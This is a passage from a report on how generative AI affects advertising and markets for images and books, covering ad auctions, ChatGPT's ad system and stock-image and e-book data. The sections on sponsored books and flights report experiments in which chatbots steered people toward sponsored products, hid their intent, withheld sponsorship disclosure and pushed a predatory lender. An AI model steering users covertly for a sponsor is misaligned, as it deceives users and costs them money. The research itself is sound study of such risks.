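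The raters often misjudged which images were AI-generated, and labelled a quarter of the human-made ones as probably or definitely AI. Vivid colours made them suspect AI, and the AI images were in fact more colourful. But they also took large faces and attractive composition as signs of human work, although both were more common in the AI images.

Viewers may avoid these ads because they dislike AI, or because images that look artificial are often worse. Human-made images that looked like AI also had a low click rate (0.55%, compared with 0.67% for other human-made images), which supports the second explanation. Labels provide a cleaner test because the image stays the same. When Lee and colleagues disclosed AI use, the click rate was about 31.5% lower than for unlabelled human-made ads, and people in the study rated identical images lower when they knew that AI had made them.

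An advertiser that gains 19% without a label and loses 31.5% with one has a strong reason not to disclose its use of AI. It is less clear whether labels help buyers. A label is a useful warning if a generated picture makes a badly made tent look sturdy, but it may put someone off a good purchase if the picture is accurate.

### Text trained on clicks

Meta has tested generated ad text on a much larger scale. Its Text Generation tool suggests alternatives to an advertiser's wording. The first version imitated a set of sample ads. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov et al., 2025) describes a successor, AdLlama, which Meta trained to write text that people click on.

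The researchers used past ads in which an advertiser had tried several texts with the same image and audience. For each pair of texts, they marked the one with the higher click rate as better. They used these pairs to train one model to score new text, then trained the ad-writing model to produce text with high scores. A penalty for length stopped it from writing ever longer ads.

From February to April 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 US advertisers either AdLlama or a model that imitated sample ads. Advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click rate (about 3.3% instead of 3.1%), with a 95% confidence interval from less than 1% to about 13%. They also created 18.5% more ad versions, so part of the gain may have come from giving Meta's system more versions to choose from.

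The study compared two AI models, so it doesn't show that either beats a human writer. Jiang and colleagues, all current or former Meta employees, measured clicks because sales were too rare to give a clear result. The two groups of advertisers were also competing for the same Facebook users, so some of the extra clicks may have been ones that advertisers with the older model would otherwise have received. If so, the gain would shrink once every advertiser had AdLlama.

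### Text written for a type of person

Generative AI also makes it cheap to write a different ad for each audience, but there is only weak evidence that doing so makes ads more effective. In *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), 400 people compared human and AI ads written for particular personality traits, and chose the AI ads 51.1% of the time, no better than chance. This suggests that AI can tailor ads about as well as people can, but it doesn't show that tailoring is worth doing. In a second study, AI ads that used psychological persuasion techniques were chosen 59.1% of the time, though they did 21.2 percentage points worse when participants recognised them as AI.

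*How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?* (El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues, 2026) measured how people responded to real ads on Meta's platforms, rather than which ads they chose in a survey. The ads promoted an article in the Guardian newspaper. LLMs wrote one general version and others for men, women, people aged 18–24 and people over 55. None of the study's three ways of tailoring the text significantly raised engagement overall. Adapting the tone and language to older people seems to have lowered their engagement, with 14% engaging with that version compared with 19% for the general one. Each version reached only about 500 to 800 people, so the test could have missed a gain of several percentage points.

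The text had a clearer effect on who saw the ad. In a separate experiment, El Fraihi and colleagues set no target audience and let Meta's system choose who saw the ad. Men made up 63% of the audience for an ad with no text, but 54% when the text used language meant for women. Two of the three versions written for older people cut older people's share of the audience from 14% to 8%. A small business that asks a chatbot to write an ad for pensioners could reach fewer of them.

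Personalisation did better in a trial in India. Kumar and Kapoor ran an experiment with more than 21,000 consumers, working with a retailer of eco-friendly products that advertises on WhatsApp. Some customers received a video in which an AI-generated presenter spoke a script written for them. Click rates for these videos were 9.4% higher than for personalised images and 6.5% higher than for a video that was the same for everyone, according to a research brief by MIT IDE (2025). The second comparison is the better guide to the effect of personalisation because both ads were videos.

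### From clicks to sales

A click is worth little to a seller unless it leads to a purchase. In the Taboola data, AI images had no significant effect on the share of clicks that led to a purchase. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence, from randomised experiments at a large cross-border online retailer.

In one experiment, 13.7 million customers received phone notifications. Staff had written about 2,000 messages for the control group. In the treatment group, about 40% of people instead received one of nearly 2.7 million AI-written messages. The share of people who bought something rose by 3%, or about one extra buyer for every 21,000 people in the treatment group. Total spending rose by 1.6%, which could easily be due to chance.

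AI did worse at writing titles for the retailer's Google ads. In a test with 1.2 million products, sales were 4.5% lower for those with AI-written titles. The difference in sales could be due to chance, but the ads also got fewer views and clicks. The model had no specific training for advertising, and Fang and colleagues suggest that it left out words that shoppers search for. AdLlama learned from thousands of past ads, so this contrast fits the idea that data on what people click matter as much as writing ability.

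Fang and colleagues also used returns to check whether customers regretted their purchases. Returns fell by 11.4% in the notification experiment and by 3.9% in another, where the retailer added AI-written product descriptions and sales rose by 2.1%. If the AI had mainly led people to buy things they didn't want, returns should have risen. But returns are an imperfect measure of regret, since customers may not bother to send a cheap item back to another country. Two of the five researchers were consultants to the retailer during the project, and a third worked there. The experiments also don't show whether the extra buyers would otherwise have bought from another shop.

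### How the auction divides the gain

In the earlier auction, a thousand views were worth $20 to advertiser A and $40 to advertiser B. B won, paid A's bid of $20 and kept a surplus of $20. The table shows what happens if AI raises the sale rate of one or both ads while the value of each sale stays the same. All figures are per thousand views.

| Change in sale rates | A's bid | B's bid | Platform's revenue | B's surplus | Sales |
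|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20 | $40 | $20 | $20 | 5 |
| Only B's doubles | $20 | $80 | $20 | $60 | 10 |
| Both double | $40 | $80 | $40 | $40 | 10 |
| Only A's rises by half | $30 | $40 | $30 | $10 | 5 |

The price depends on the runner-up, so the platform gains nothing when only the winner's ad improves. If both ads improve, the platform and B each gain $20. A platform therefore has a good reason to offer the same AI tools to every advertiser, as Meta does, and to offer them free.

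In the last row, nobody sees A's better ad, and B makes the same five sales as before. But A can now bid more, so B pays $6 per sale instead of $4. The platform's extra $10 comes entirely from B.

Buyers could pay part of this, because B pays the extra $2 on every sale and so has a reason to raise its price. Saving $100 on a designer gives B much less reason to cut its price, because the designer costs the same however many items B sells.

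Even the rows with ten sales may overstate what the economy gains, because an advertiser counts a customer taken from a rival as a sale. Suppose 100 people will each buy one pair of shoes from one of two shops, which earn $10 per pair before advertising. Whichever shop wins the only ad space sells 60 pairs, and the other sells 40. Winning brings 20 more sales than losing, worth $200, so both shops bid $200 and the platform earns $200. If AI makes the ad more persuasive, the winner might sell 70 pairs and the loser 30. The difference is then 40 sales, so both bid $400. People still buy 100 pairs of shoes, but the platform's revenue doubles and the shops' combined profit falls from $800 to $600.

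Meta's results are consistent with advertisers bidding more. Meta reported that its average price per ad rose 9% in 2025, while the number of ads it showed rose 12%. In the third quarter of 2026, the price was 14% higher than a year earlier and the number of ads was 10% higher, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026). When a company sells more of something at a higher price, demand has usually grown. Better ads could explain that growth, but so could better targeting, more advertisers or a growing economy.

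Meta keeps only part of this money as profit. Its operating income fell by 37%, to $13.0 billion, in the same quarter because costs rose by 68%. Meta doesn't split these costs between advertising and its other AI work, but some of what advertisers pay probably goes to the companies that supply Meta with chips, data centres and electricity.

### Small advertisers

Cheaper ad production helps small firms most because they spread the cost of an ad over fewer sales. TUM School of Management (2024) put the cost of an AI image at $0.04 and a freelance designer's at $100. At B's original surplus of $20 per thousand views, a seller needs 5,000 views to earn back the cost of the designer's image but only two to earn back the cost of the AI image. Either cost is negligible for a company whose ad gets ten million views.

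In a survey by Amazon Ads, which sells advertising, 74% of small and medium-sized businesses were using or testing AI for ads. Their marketing leaders estimated that it could save them 5.6 hours a week, though about half felt overwhelmed by the number of tools. Exner and colleagues found that smaller, less experienced advertisers gained more clicks from AI images than large ones did. In *AI Advertising and Seller Innovation*, Sohn, Han and Lee (2026) similarly found that AI advertising did less to increase innovation among sellers who had advertised often before. Fang and colleagues' estimates also tended to show larger gains for small and new sellers, but were too imprecise to be conclusive.

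None of these studies counts how many new firms entered a market or survived in it. Cheap ads also help every other small firm enter, and these firms all compete for the same ad space. Suppose AI lets a new seller, C, join the original auction. If a thousand views are worth $35 to C, B still wins but now pays $35, and C sells nothing. If they are worth $50 to C, C wins, pays $40 and keeps $10. The platform earns at least $15 more in both cases, while C gains only if its offer is good enough to beat B's.

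How much of the gain a platform can take depends on whether advertisers can buy ads elsewhere. Generative AI may give them more options, because a shop that could never afford a television commercial can now make one. Digiday's *Media Buying Briefing* reports that the broadcasters Comcast, ITV and Channel 4 hope to win advertising money back from online platforms, and that Amazon is using its own AI tools to attract medium-sized advertisers. A seller can take a generated video to any of these companies, but not the record of which ads worked on Facebook, and Meta's tools will probably write better ads for Facebook than an outsider's can. Advertisers paid for the tests that produced this record, and their rivals now benefit from it through AdLlama.

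Small advertisers also have little choice but to trust what the platform says about its own tools, because testing them is expensive. To detect reliably whether new text raises its click rate from 3.1% to 3.3%, the gain in Meta's experiment, a shop would have to show each version about 120,000 times. At $20 per thousand views, this would cost nearly $5,000. Detecting the same relative increase in sales, starting from B's rate of 0.5%, would take more than 700,000 views of each version and cost almost $29,000.

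Meta's built-in comparison tool does not solve this problem. It divides people into separate groups, but within each group Meta's system still picks the people who seem most likely to respond to that particular ad, so a difference in results can come from the audience instead of the ad. In El Fraihi and colleagues' test, tailored ads did better on Meta's cost measures in most groups, although engagement was not significantly higher. An advertiser who looked only at those cost measures would have concluded that tailoring worked. Hardly any small advertisers can afford to study this question alone, but platforms could answer it by running properly randomised tests across thousands of them and letting outside researchers analyse the sales.

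## What happens when a chatbot recommends products?

A chatbot can show ads next to its answers or favour some products in the answers themselves. By December 2026 several large assistants showed ads, but none of the companies behind them had announced that sellers could pay to change an answer. In the main experiments, researchers told the models to promote certain products, so the results show how far a chatbot could sway shoppers if its owner wanted it to, not what ChatGPT does now.

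### Which assistants carry ads?

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the US on 9 February 2026, as it announced in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). By 21 October it offered ads in 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The ads go to adults who use the free version or Go, a low-cost subscription. Free users can turn ads off, but they then get fewer messages a day.

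Google shows ads in AI Overviews, the generated summaries on its search pages, and has tested them in AI Mode, which answers searches as a conversation. Osmundson (2026), in *Google Privacy Update Lets Connected Apps Shape AI Mode Ads*, reports that Google changed its privacy policy in October 2026 so that information from a user's connected Gmail, Photos and Drive apps can shape the ads in AI Mode. Google's separate chatbot app, Gemini, still had no ads in early December, but Horne (2026), in *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context*, describes a vacancy for an engineering director to build them. The listing calls for models that combine clues from several messages to detect when someone may want to buy something. A year earlier, Google's head of advertising had said the company had no current plans for ads in Gemini.

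Qiu and Mei reviewed companies' published policies in May 2026 and list Microsoft among the firms that show paid ads separately from the assistant's answer. Anthropic has declined to carry ads. Its policy for Claude rules out sponsored links beside conversations, advertisers' influence on answers, and unrequested product placements. Qiu and Mei knew of no publicly documented service that auctions space inside the text of an answer.

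ChatGPT's ad revenue is still small relative to its number of users. In *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), OpenAI reported annualised ad revenue of $1 billion and more than 1 billion weekly users, or about $1 per user per year, although many of those users see no ads. Facebook made $3.18 per user per month in 2022. OpenAI has signed deals with two advertising technology firms to fill unsold ad space, according to The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*. OpenAI therefore has a strong financial reason to make its ads more effective, and the limits it has set itself will matter more as its ad business grows.

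### How does ChatGPT choose an ad?

One system writes ChatGPT's reply and another chooses the ad. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how the ad system turns the conversation into search queries and lists of numbers that represent its meaning, then uses them to look up possible ads. A language model also reads the conversation and suggests ads. Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026) explains that an auction then selects the ad. If the ad system fails, the reply still arrives on time.

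Ads in ChatGPT are labelled and normally sit below the reply. Someone who asks about recipes, for example, may see an ad for a grocery delivery service. Since October OpenAI has also offered a visual format, introduced in *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026), that appears while ChatGPT generates an image. OpenAI keeps ads away from conversations about health, mental health and politics. It gives advertisers only totals, such as the number of views and clicks, and does not let them read users' chats.

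Keeping ads out of the answer does not make the advertised product good value. In *Ads in ChatGPT*, its guide for advertisers, OpenAI recommends starting with a maximum bid of $3–5 per click. If one click in 20 leads to a sale, a seller who pays $4 per click spends $80 on ads for each sale. The tent shop that earned $30 on each tent could not afford this, but a software company that earns several hundred dollars from a new customer could. The ads will therefore tend to come from sellers with large margins, unless clicks from ChatGPT lead to sales unusually often.

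Ads in a chatbot may help people find products that suit them, because people describe their needs to a chatbot in more detail than they type into a search box. OpenAI cites an online shop that made three dollars in sales for every dollar it spent on ads, and a partner firm that found more than 80% of the visitors from its ChatGPT ads were new customers. The second figure fits the informative view of advertising. But OpenAI picked both examples, and neither shows how many of these people would have bought the same thing anyway, or whether they got a good deal.

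Conversation data can also leave a chatbot without passing through its ad system. For *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan and Vekaria (2026) entered a sensitive prompt into 20 popular chatbots and recorded the data each one sent out. Seventeen shared some information with at least one outside company. Fifteen sent the conversation's web address or identifier to outside advertising, analytics or social media services, and three sent readable pieces of the conversation to Microsoft Clarity, a tool that records how people use a website. A user who trusts a company's promise about advertisers may not realise that other trackers are running on the same page.

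### An experiment with sponsored books

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested what happens when a company instructs its chatbot to sell products. In January and February 2026, 2,012 people in the US who regularly read e-books each chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 real Kindle titles. The books cost $7.40 on average, and participants expected to receive the one they picked. The researchers marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored.

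About 400 people used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. The others were split into four groups and talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. For one group, the chatbot placed the sponsored book first among its suggestions but described every book neutrally. For the other three, it had instructions to persuade people to choose sponsored books. One of these three groups was warned and saw "Sponsored" labels, and in another the chatbot also had instructions to hide what it was doing.

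| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book once told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, placed first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chat, placed first, neutral text | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chat, told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Chat, told to persuade, with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
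| Chat, told to persuade subtly | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

If people had ignored the promotion, about 20% would have chosen a sponsored book by chance. Placement alone therefore had very little effect. People using the neutral chatbot chose sponsored books more often than chance would predict, but the 4.4-point gap between it and the search page could be due to random variation. Telling the model to persuade added another 34.4 points. The five models were about equally persuasive, so the ability to persuade does not seem to depend on one company's training.

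The models promoted sponsored books largely by neglecting the alternatives. They wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one, and were much more likely to add caveats to the unsponsored one. They rarely made false claims. People were most likely to choose the sponsored book when the model had hedged about the other books or described them flatly. The researchers did not control which techniques the model used, so this pattern is only suggestive. But it points to a problem for regulators, who may find nothing wrong even if they check every statement about the sponsored book, because the bias lies in how little the model wrote about the others.

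### Why the labels did so little

Labels and a warning lowered the share of participants who chose a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, a difference that was not statistically significant. The true reduction could have been as large as about 12 points, but even then nearly half of participants would have chosen a sponsored book. The chatbot promoted the sponsored books just as strongly when they were labelled. Participants who knew a book was sponsored still had only the chatbot's descriptions to judge by, and the sponsored book had the longest and warmest one.

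Salvi and colleagues measured detection by asking people whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Each person's score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias. When the model persuaded openly, only 22.3% of people reported any bias, but 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored. Low scores therefore came mostly from people who noticed no bias, rather than from people who named the wrong books.

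The 35.1% score probably understates how many people in the labelled group noticed the labels, because a person could see the word "Sponsored", think it normal and report no bias. Participants' choices are better evidence that the labels failed, since they do not depend on what people understood by "bias".

Models that hid their intent wrote more evenly about all the books, and their success rate fell by about 20 points. It was still 14 points higher than with neutral placement, and fewer than one person in six noticed any bias. A company worried about its reputation might well accept the lower success rate to make the bias harder to notice.

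### Did the persuaded readers lose anything?

After choosing, participants could keep the book or take $1 instead. Depending on the group, 30.3% to 38.7% kept the book, and no difference between groups was statistically significant. The researchers then revealed which books had been sponsored and let participants choose again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had used a persuasive chatbot and hardly changed in the search group.

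Persuaded readers stood by their choices as often as the others. Salvi and colleagues conclude from this that the models had created real conviction, which is a reasonable reading of a weak test. About two thirds of people preferred $1 to a book that cost $7.40 on average, and in a pilot almost everyone preferred $2, so most participants had little at stake when they followed the chatbot's advice. People might resist more when they spend their own money. With about 400 people per group, the experiment could also have missed a difference of several percentage points in how many kept the book.

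The design also removed the main way such advice could harm buyers. Because the researchers chose the sponsored books at random, these books were on average as cheap and as good as the rest. Real sponsors are not a random fifth of sellers. If sponsored products cost $2 more than equally good alternatives, moving from neutral placement to persuasion would cost every 100 shoppers about $69 in total, since 34.4 more of them would buy the sponsored product. If good sellers were the most willing to sponsor, as Nelson's theory of advertising predicts, the same persuasion could leave shoppers better off. The experiment measures how much a chatbot can shift demand, but finding out whether that shift helps or harms shoppers would require a separate study of real sponsors.

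### When the sponsored flight costs twice as much

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as assistants for a company that sells flights. When a customer asked for a recommendation, the model had to choose between a cheap flight and a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much. The company's standing instructions, which a customer would not see, suggested prioritising sponsored airlines but did not require it.

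Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. Their successors may behave differently, but the spread shows that a company can train a model to resist such a suggestion.

Customers who seemed well off received worse advice. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to them 64.1% of the time, compared with 48.6% for customers who seemed poor. If the cheap flight cost $200 and the sponsored one $380, well-off customers who followed the advice would overpay by $115 on average, and poor customers by $87. As with the FTC's baby thermometers, the listed prices are the same for everyone, but the recommendation depends on clues about the customer's income.

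Wu and colleagues also tested how the models behaved once they had a sponsor. When a customer asked for a particular airline that was not a sponsor, GPT-5.1 brought up a sponsored alternative roughly nine times in ten. GPT-5.1 failed to disclose the sponsorship in 89% of cases, and Claude 4.5 Opus in 98%. A company that did this to real customers could be breaking US rules against deceptive advertising. GPT-5.1 also recommended a lender with predatory terms 71% of the time when that lender was a sponsor. Claude was among the models most likely to choose the cheap flight but almost never mentioned the sponsorship, so relying on any single test can be misleading.

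Customers may be able to protect themselves fairly easily. A reanalysis published in May 2026 found that a short instruction from the user removed most of the effect. The models had received a mild suggestion from the company and nothing from the customer about how to weigh price, so a clear request could change what they recommended. The headline figures therefore look less like evidence of a fixed preference for sponsors. But a customer has to know about the conflict to think of giving the instruction, and most people in the book experiment did not suspect anything. A company could also write a firmer instruction of its own.

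### Ads inside the reply

In the book and flight tests, the user was already shopping. In *Ads that Talk Back*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied a chatbot that worked personalised product ads into its replies to other requests. They randomly assigned 179 people to a chatbot with no ads, labelled ads or unlabelled ads. People had trouble spotting the ads, and rated replies with hidden ads more highly than replies without any. Once they learned about the ads, however, they found them manipulative and intrusive.

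A reply that mentions a specific product can seem more concrete and helpful, which may explain the higher ratings. The ratings suggest that users' complaints may not deter companies from hiding ads in chatbot replies. A company that tested hidden ads and looked only at satisfaction scores could conclude that its users liked the ads.

Participants who wanted different ads tended to ask the chatbot instead of clicking on the disclosure. More people might therefore use a privacy setting if they could change it by asking the chatbot rather than through a menu, provided the chatbot applies the change.

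### Do these results apply to ChatGPT today?

In the persuasion experiments, a chatbot that tried to persuade people to choose sponsored books nearly tripled how often they chose them. OpenAI says it does not use this arrangement. ChatGPT's ads are closer to the placement conditions, where promotion hardly changed what people chose. The size of the effect could differ, because ChatGPT's ads appear below the reply instead of first in a list and come from advertisers who match the topic instead of a random fifth of sellers. But the persuasion result is not a good reason to expect a separate, labelled ad to triple a product's sales.

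OpenAI reported in March 2026 that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed the ads. This is mildly reassuring about how annoying the ads are, but it is poor evidence that the answers are unbiased, because users in both Salvi's and Tang's experiments failed to notice bias that the researchers had deliberately added.

Outsiders could test OpenAI's promise that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. They could open many free accounts, turn ads off in a random half, and ask the same shopping questions on every account. If advertisers' products appeared equally often in both groups' answers, the ads shown to an account would probably not be affecting its answers. This test would not detect a bias that OpenAI had built into the model for everyone. To look for one, researchers could track how often ChatGPT recommends brands before and after they start advertising,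 and compare the change with that for similar brands that never advertise.

In September 2026 OpenAI began testing business-sponsored agents with some US advertisers, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI将ChatGPT广告扩展至26个新市场，覆盖国家增至89个* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters report. These agents could bring the experiments closer to real life, because a business that pays for an agent will want it to sell. If users know who the sponsor is, the nearest comparison is the labelled chatbot in Salvi and colleagues' book experiment, which still persuaded 55.5% of readers. Users may be more sceptical of a shop's own agent, as they are of a salesperson, than of a general assistant that recommends the shop's products, but the experiment did not test this.

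### The case for shopping assistants

Salvi and colleagues cite surveys in which 30–45% of US consumers used generative AI to research products, and about 23% made a purchase with its help in December 2025. An AI assistant can help shoppers turn a vague wish into a list of requirements, compare many products against that list and spot misleading claims. Economists since Stigler have argued that high prices persist partly because this work takes time.

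Suppose shops charge between $80 and $100 for the same headphones, with every price in that range equally likely, and checking one shop takes $2 worth of time. A person who checks two shops finds a lowest price of $86.67 on average and spends $4 worth of time, for a total cost of $90.67. Checking a third would lower the expected price by only $1.67, less than the time is worth. An assistant that checks 19 shops in a few seconds would find a price of about $81. The shopper saves nearly $10, and if enough people shop this way, the shops that charge $100 will have to cut their prices.

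A biased assistant can still be useful in this example. If it sends the shopper to a sponsor that charges $88, they are $2.67 better off than they were after checking two shops alone, though $7 worse off than with an honest assistant. People could use the biased assistant for years and be right to prefer it to searching on their own. Heavy use would then show that assistants save effort, but not whether their owners take part of the saving.

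Better search does not guarantee that people spend less. In Zac and Gal's experiment, 265 shoppers had €15 each to spend, and those who had help from AI spent more. As in the ad-blocker studies, spending alone cannot show whether they were better off. Some may have found a more expensive product that suited them better, while the assistant may have persuaded others to buy one that didn't.

The AI in Zac and Gal's experiment also showed people established brands. A language model learns from existing text, and much more of it concerns well-known products than new ones. Fame may be a sensible guide to quality, since a brand with thousands of good reviews is a safer choice than one that launched last month, but relying on it could make it harder for a better or cheaper entrant to find its first customers. Ads might then help, because an entrant that never appears in the answer could buy a place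 below it, though the price per click would determine how many could afford to.

### When an AI agent does the buying

Some people let an AI agent choose a product and buy it for them. An agent does not get tired, so it could compare every seller each time a household runs out of coffee, and it has no emotional response to a sponsor's attractive packaging. Shops would find it harder to rely on customers who buy the same thing out of habit. But the user sees even less of the process than someone who reads a chatbot's recommendations, and may never learn which products the agent rejected.

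Companies other than the agent's maker can also introduce ads. Agents connect to outside programs that supply tools and data, and some of these programs serve ads, the subject of *Ads for Agents* (2026). An assistant whose maker refuses all advertising could therefore still receive a sponsored message while carrying out a task. A promise to keep a service free of ads would have to cover how the agent treats such messages as well as what appears on the user's screen.

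### Could a platform and its sellers keep prices high together?

If most customers arrive through one assistant, its owner can influence how sellers set their prices. Economists call it tacit collusion when firms keep prices high without any agreement, because each has learned that a price cut would be unprofitable. The assistant's owner can use its control over recommendations to make price cuts unprofitable.

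Suppose two shops sell the same coffee machine, which costs each shop $45 and is worth $80 to every buyer. The chatbot's owner takes a 10% commission on each sale. If the chatbot always recommends the cheaper shop, the two shops undercut each other until the price reaches $50, which leaves the seller $45 after commission, just enough to cover its cost. The chatbot's owner earns $5 per sale, and each buyer gains $30.

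Now suppose the assistant divides its recommendations equally between the shops at any price up to $80. A shop that cuts its price wins no extra customers, so both charge $80. The platform earns $8 per sale instead of $5, each shop makes $27 per machine, and buyers gain nothing. The companies don't need to discuss prices, and the platform might not even intend the result, since a recommendation system trained to increase commission could arrive at it by trial and error.

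Selling sponsored clicks can also give a platform a reason to prefer sellers with high prices, even when it takes no commission. Two such shops would bid against each other for clicks, and much of their extra profit would go to the platform.

This is a worked example, and no study covered here has found a chatbot doing this. It also assumes that buyers follow the recommendation without looking elsewhere. If they can easily check another assistant or a shop's own website, the platform risks losing them. With 100 buyers, the platform earns $500 by recommending the cheapest machine and $800 by keeping the price at $80, if everyone stays. The higher price earns it more unless at least 38 buyers leave, and those who never see the $50 price have little reason to do so.

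## What does cheap generated content do to markets for images, books, music and reviews?

Generated content is itself a product in the markets for stock photos, e-books and music. Cheaper production should give buyers more variety and lower prices. But buyers also have more to sort through, and human makers may earn too little to continue. AI models learn from human work, so if many makers quit, the models could eventually have less new material to learn from.

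More choice can leave buyers worse off when they have to search. Suppose a reader wants a crime novel, and 20 of the 100 available are good. Reading a sample takes $1 worth of time. A reader who picks at random needs about five samples to find a good novel, so the search costs about $5. AI then adds 200 novels, of which 10 are good. Now 30 of the 300 novels are good, so the reader needs about ten samples and the search costs about $10. If a good novel is worth $12 to the reader and sells for $4, the expected gain of $3 becomes a loss of $2, and the reader gives up.

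Ratings can prevent this. If they screen out nine in ten of the bad novels, the search cost rises only from about $1.40 to $1.90, a small increase in return for 50% more good novels. The effect of a flood of novels therefore depends on how well buyers can filter out the bad ones.

### An image marketplace that let AI in

*Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) studies one of the largest marketplaces for stock images, which businesses and journalists license. In December 2022 the platform announced that it would admit AI images, and the policy took effect six months later. Sellers had to label AI images and could lose their accounts if they lied.

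The platform still barred AI-generated pictures of real brands because of copyright concerns, so the researchers used brand searches as a control group. They compared more than 1,400 ordinary search terms, such as "tennis ball", with 395 brand names, such as Starbucks, before and after the change. The table gives their main estimates as percentages.

| Monthly outcome after AI images arrived | All images | Images made without AI |
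|---|---|---|
| New images | +119% | −20% |
| Active sellers | +89% | −22% |
| Sales | +48% | −32% |
| Share of new images sold | −4.8 points | −5.6 points |

Unlike the crime reader, buyers did not abandon the site, so the extra images seem to have been worth the extra searching. But how much sales rose is uncertain, because the data show whether an image ever sold but not when. The main estimate assumes that every sale came in the first month. When Goldberg and Lam instead spread sales over later months, they estimate that total sales rose by only 13%, while sales of human-made images still fell by about a third.

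Variety within each search term rose by about 6% on the main measure, and AI images often looked unlike anything the site had offered before. The researchers measured quality with a model that predicts from an image's content whether it will sell, and the average score barely changed, rising from about 49 to 50 out of 100. The model was trained on images made before AI arrived, so it gives higher scores to pictures that resemble past successes.

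### Who gained from the AI images?

Buyers on this platform pay for a subscription that covers a set number of images. The pricing policy did not change when AI arrived, so buyers gained from wider choice rather than lower prices. The platform and the new sellers who used AI gained sales.

Photographers and illustrators who worked without AI were left worse off. A seller earns about $1 each time a buyer on a typical plan uses an image. Suppose a photographer spends $40 on a shoot that produces 200 images. If 24% of them sell, the normal share for ordinary search terms before AI, the shoot brings in $48 and makes a profit of $8. If the share falls by 5.6 percentage points, the shoot brings in about $37 and loses $3. Someone who generates 200 images for $5 still makes a good profit. Some artists apparently expected this, since output of human-made images fell by 14% between the announcement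 and the arrival of AI images.

The change did not make sales more concentrated overall, because many sellers used AI. But among human-made images, the usual index of concentration rose by 539 points from an average of about 1,400. When US competition authorities review mergers, they treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Buyers who want only human-made images now have fewer independent sellers to choose from.

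Niche subjects changed most. For search terms with fewer images than the median of 374, the number of new images rose by 163% and sales by 63%, compared with 85% and 35% for larger ones. High production costs, rather than a lack of interest, had probably kept many of these niches small.

Goldberg and Lam warn that niches are also most at risk of losing their human makers. Their figures support this only in part. By the end of the data in 2024, human output had fallen by 13% in small markets and by 25% in large ones. But the share of human-made images that sold fell more in small markets, by 7.2 percentage points compared with 4.2 in large ones. Each picture in a niche now earns less, which could drive more people out later, and a niche with only three photographers can easily lose them all.

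Makers who stay in the market may also put in less effort. In an experiment in *Better Technology, Worse Motivation* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2025), professional illustrators using AI improved their work quickly at first, but further effort then added little. Many stopped early and accepted a worse final picture to save time. This may suit a buyer who needs a simple illustration quickly, but it could mean fewer outstanding pictures.

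### Three times as many books

The image marketplace labels AI work, and buyers can filter it out. Amazon requires authors to tell it when text is AI-generated but does not pass this information on to readers.

*AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) reports that the number of new English-language e-books on Amazon rose from about 100,000 a month in 2022 to more than 300,000 in late 2025. Amazon said its internal figures showed less growth but would not share them, according to a press report quoted by FlowingData. The researchers also ran 1,000-word previews of about 48,000 books through an AI detector. It found almost no AI text in books from 2022, but the share of new books in which it detected AI text rose to 30% during 2023 and passed 60% during 2025.

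Most of these books attract few readers. Books with AI text had 5.9 ratings on average, compared with 81.9 for the others. Part of this gap exists because AI books are newer, but Reimers and Waldfogel still found 61% fewer ratings after adjusting for age and category. Much of the remaining gap comes from which authors use AI, since it shrank to a little over a third of its size in comparisons of books by the same author. The gap also narrowed between 2023 and 2025, apparently because the technology improved.

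The influx of generated books made no difference to how popular the top 200 new books in each category were each month. Below that level, the book at any given rank was more popular than earlier books at the same rank, so readers had more moderately good books to choose from.

Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that AI books raised the consumer surplus from new books by 0.4% in 2023, 3% in 2024 and 7% in 2025. Because most people buy none of these books, their formula comes down to roughly:

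gain = (1 + use of AI books ÷ use of human books)^(1 − σ) − 1

Their results imply that in 2025 AI books got about 13 ratings for every 100 that human-written books got. The number σ describes how easily one book replaces another. The gain would be 13% if σ were 0, with AI books taking relatively few readers from other books, and would fall to zero if σ were 1, with books interchangeable. The researchers use 0.443 from earlier work, which gives a gain of 7%, while a σ of 0.75 would give 3%. In an earlier draft, from January 2026, Reimers and Waldfogel estimated the long-run gain at a quarter to a half, but they did not use AI detection to separate AI books from the rest.

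Even the lower estimate may be too high, because this kind of model cannot capture the harm from having too many books. It assumes that readers compare every book without any effort, so each extra book raises surplus a little, however bad it is. It also counts every use of a book as a benefit, although some readers might have refused the book if they had known how the author wrote it.

### Do human authors lose readers or income?

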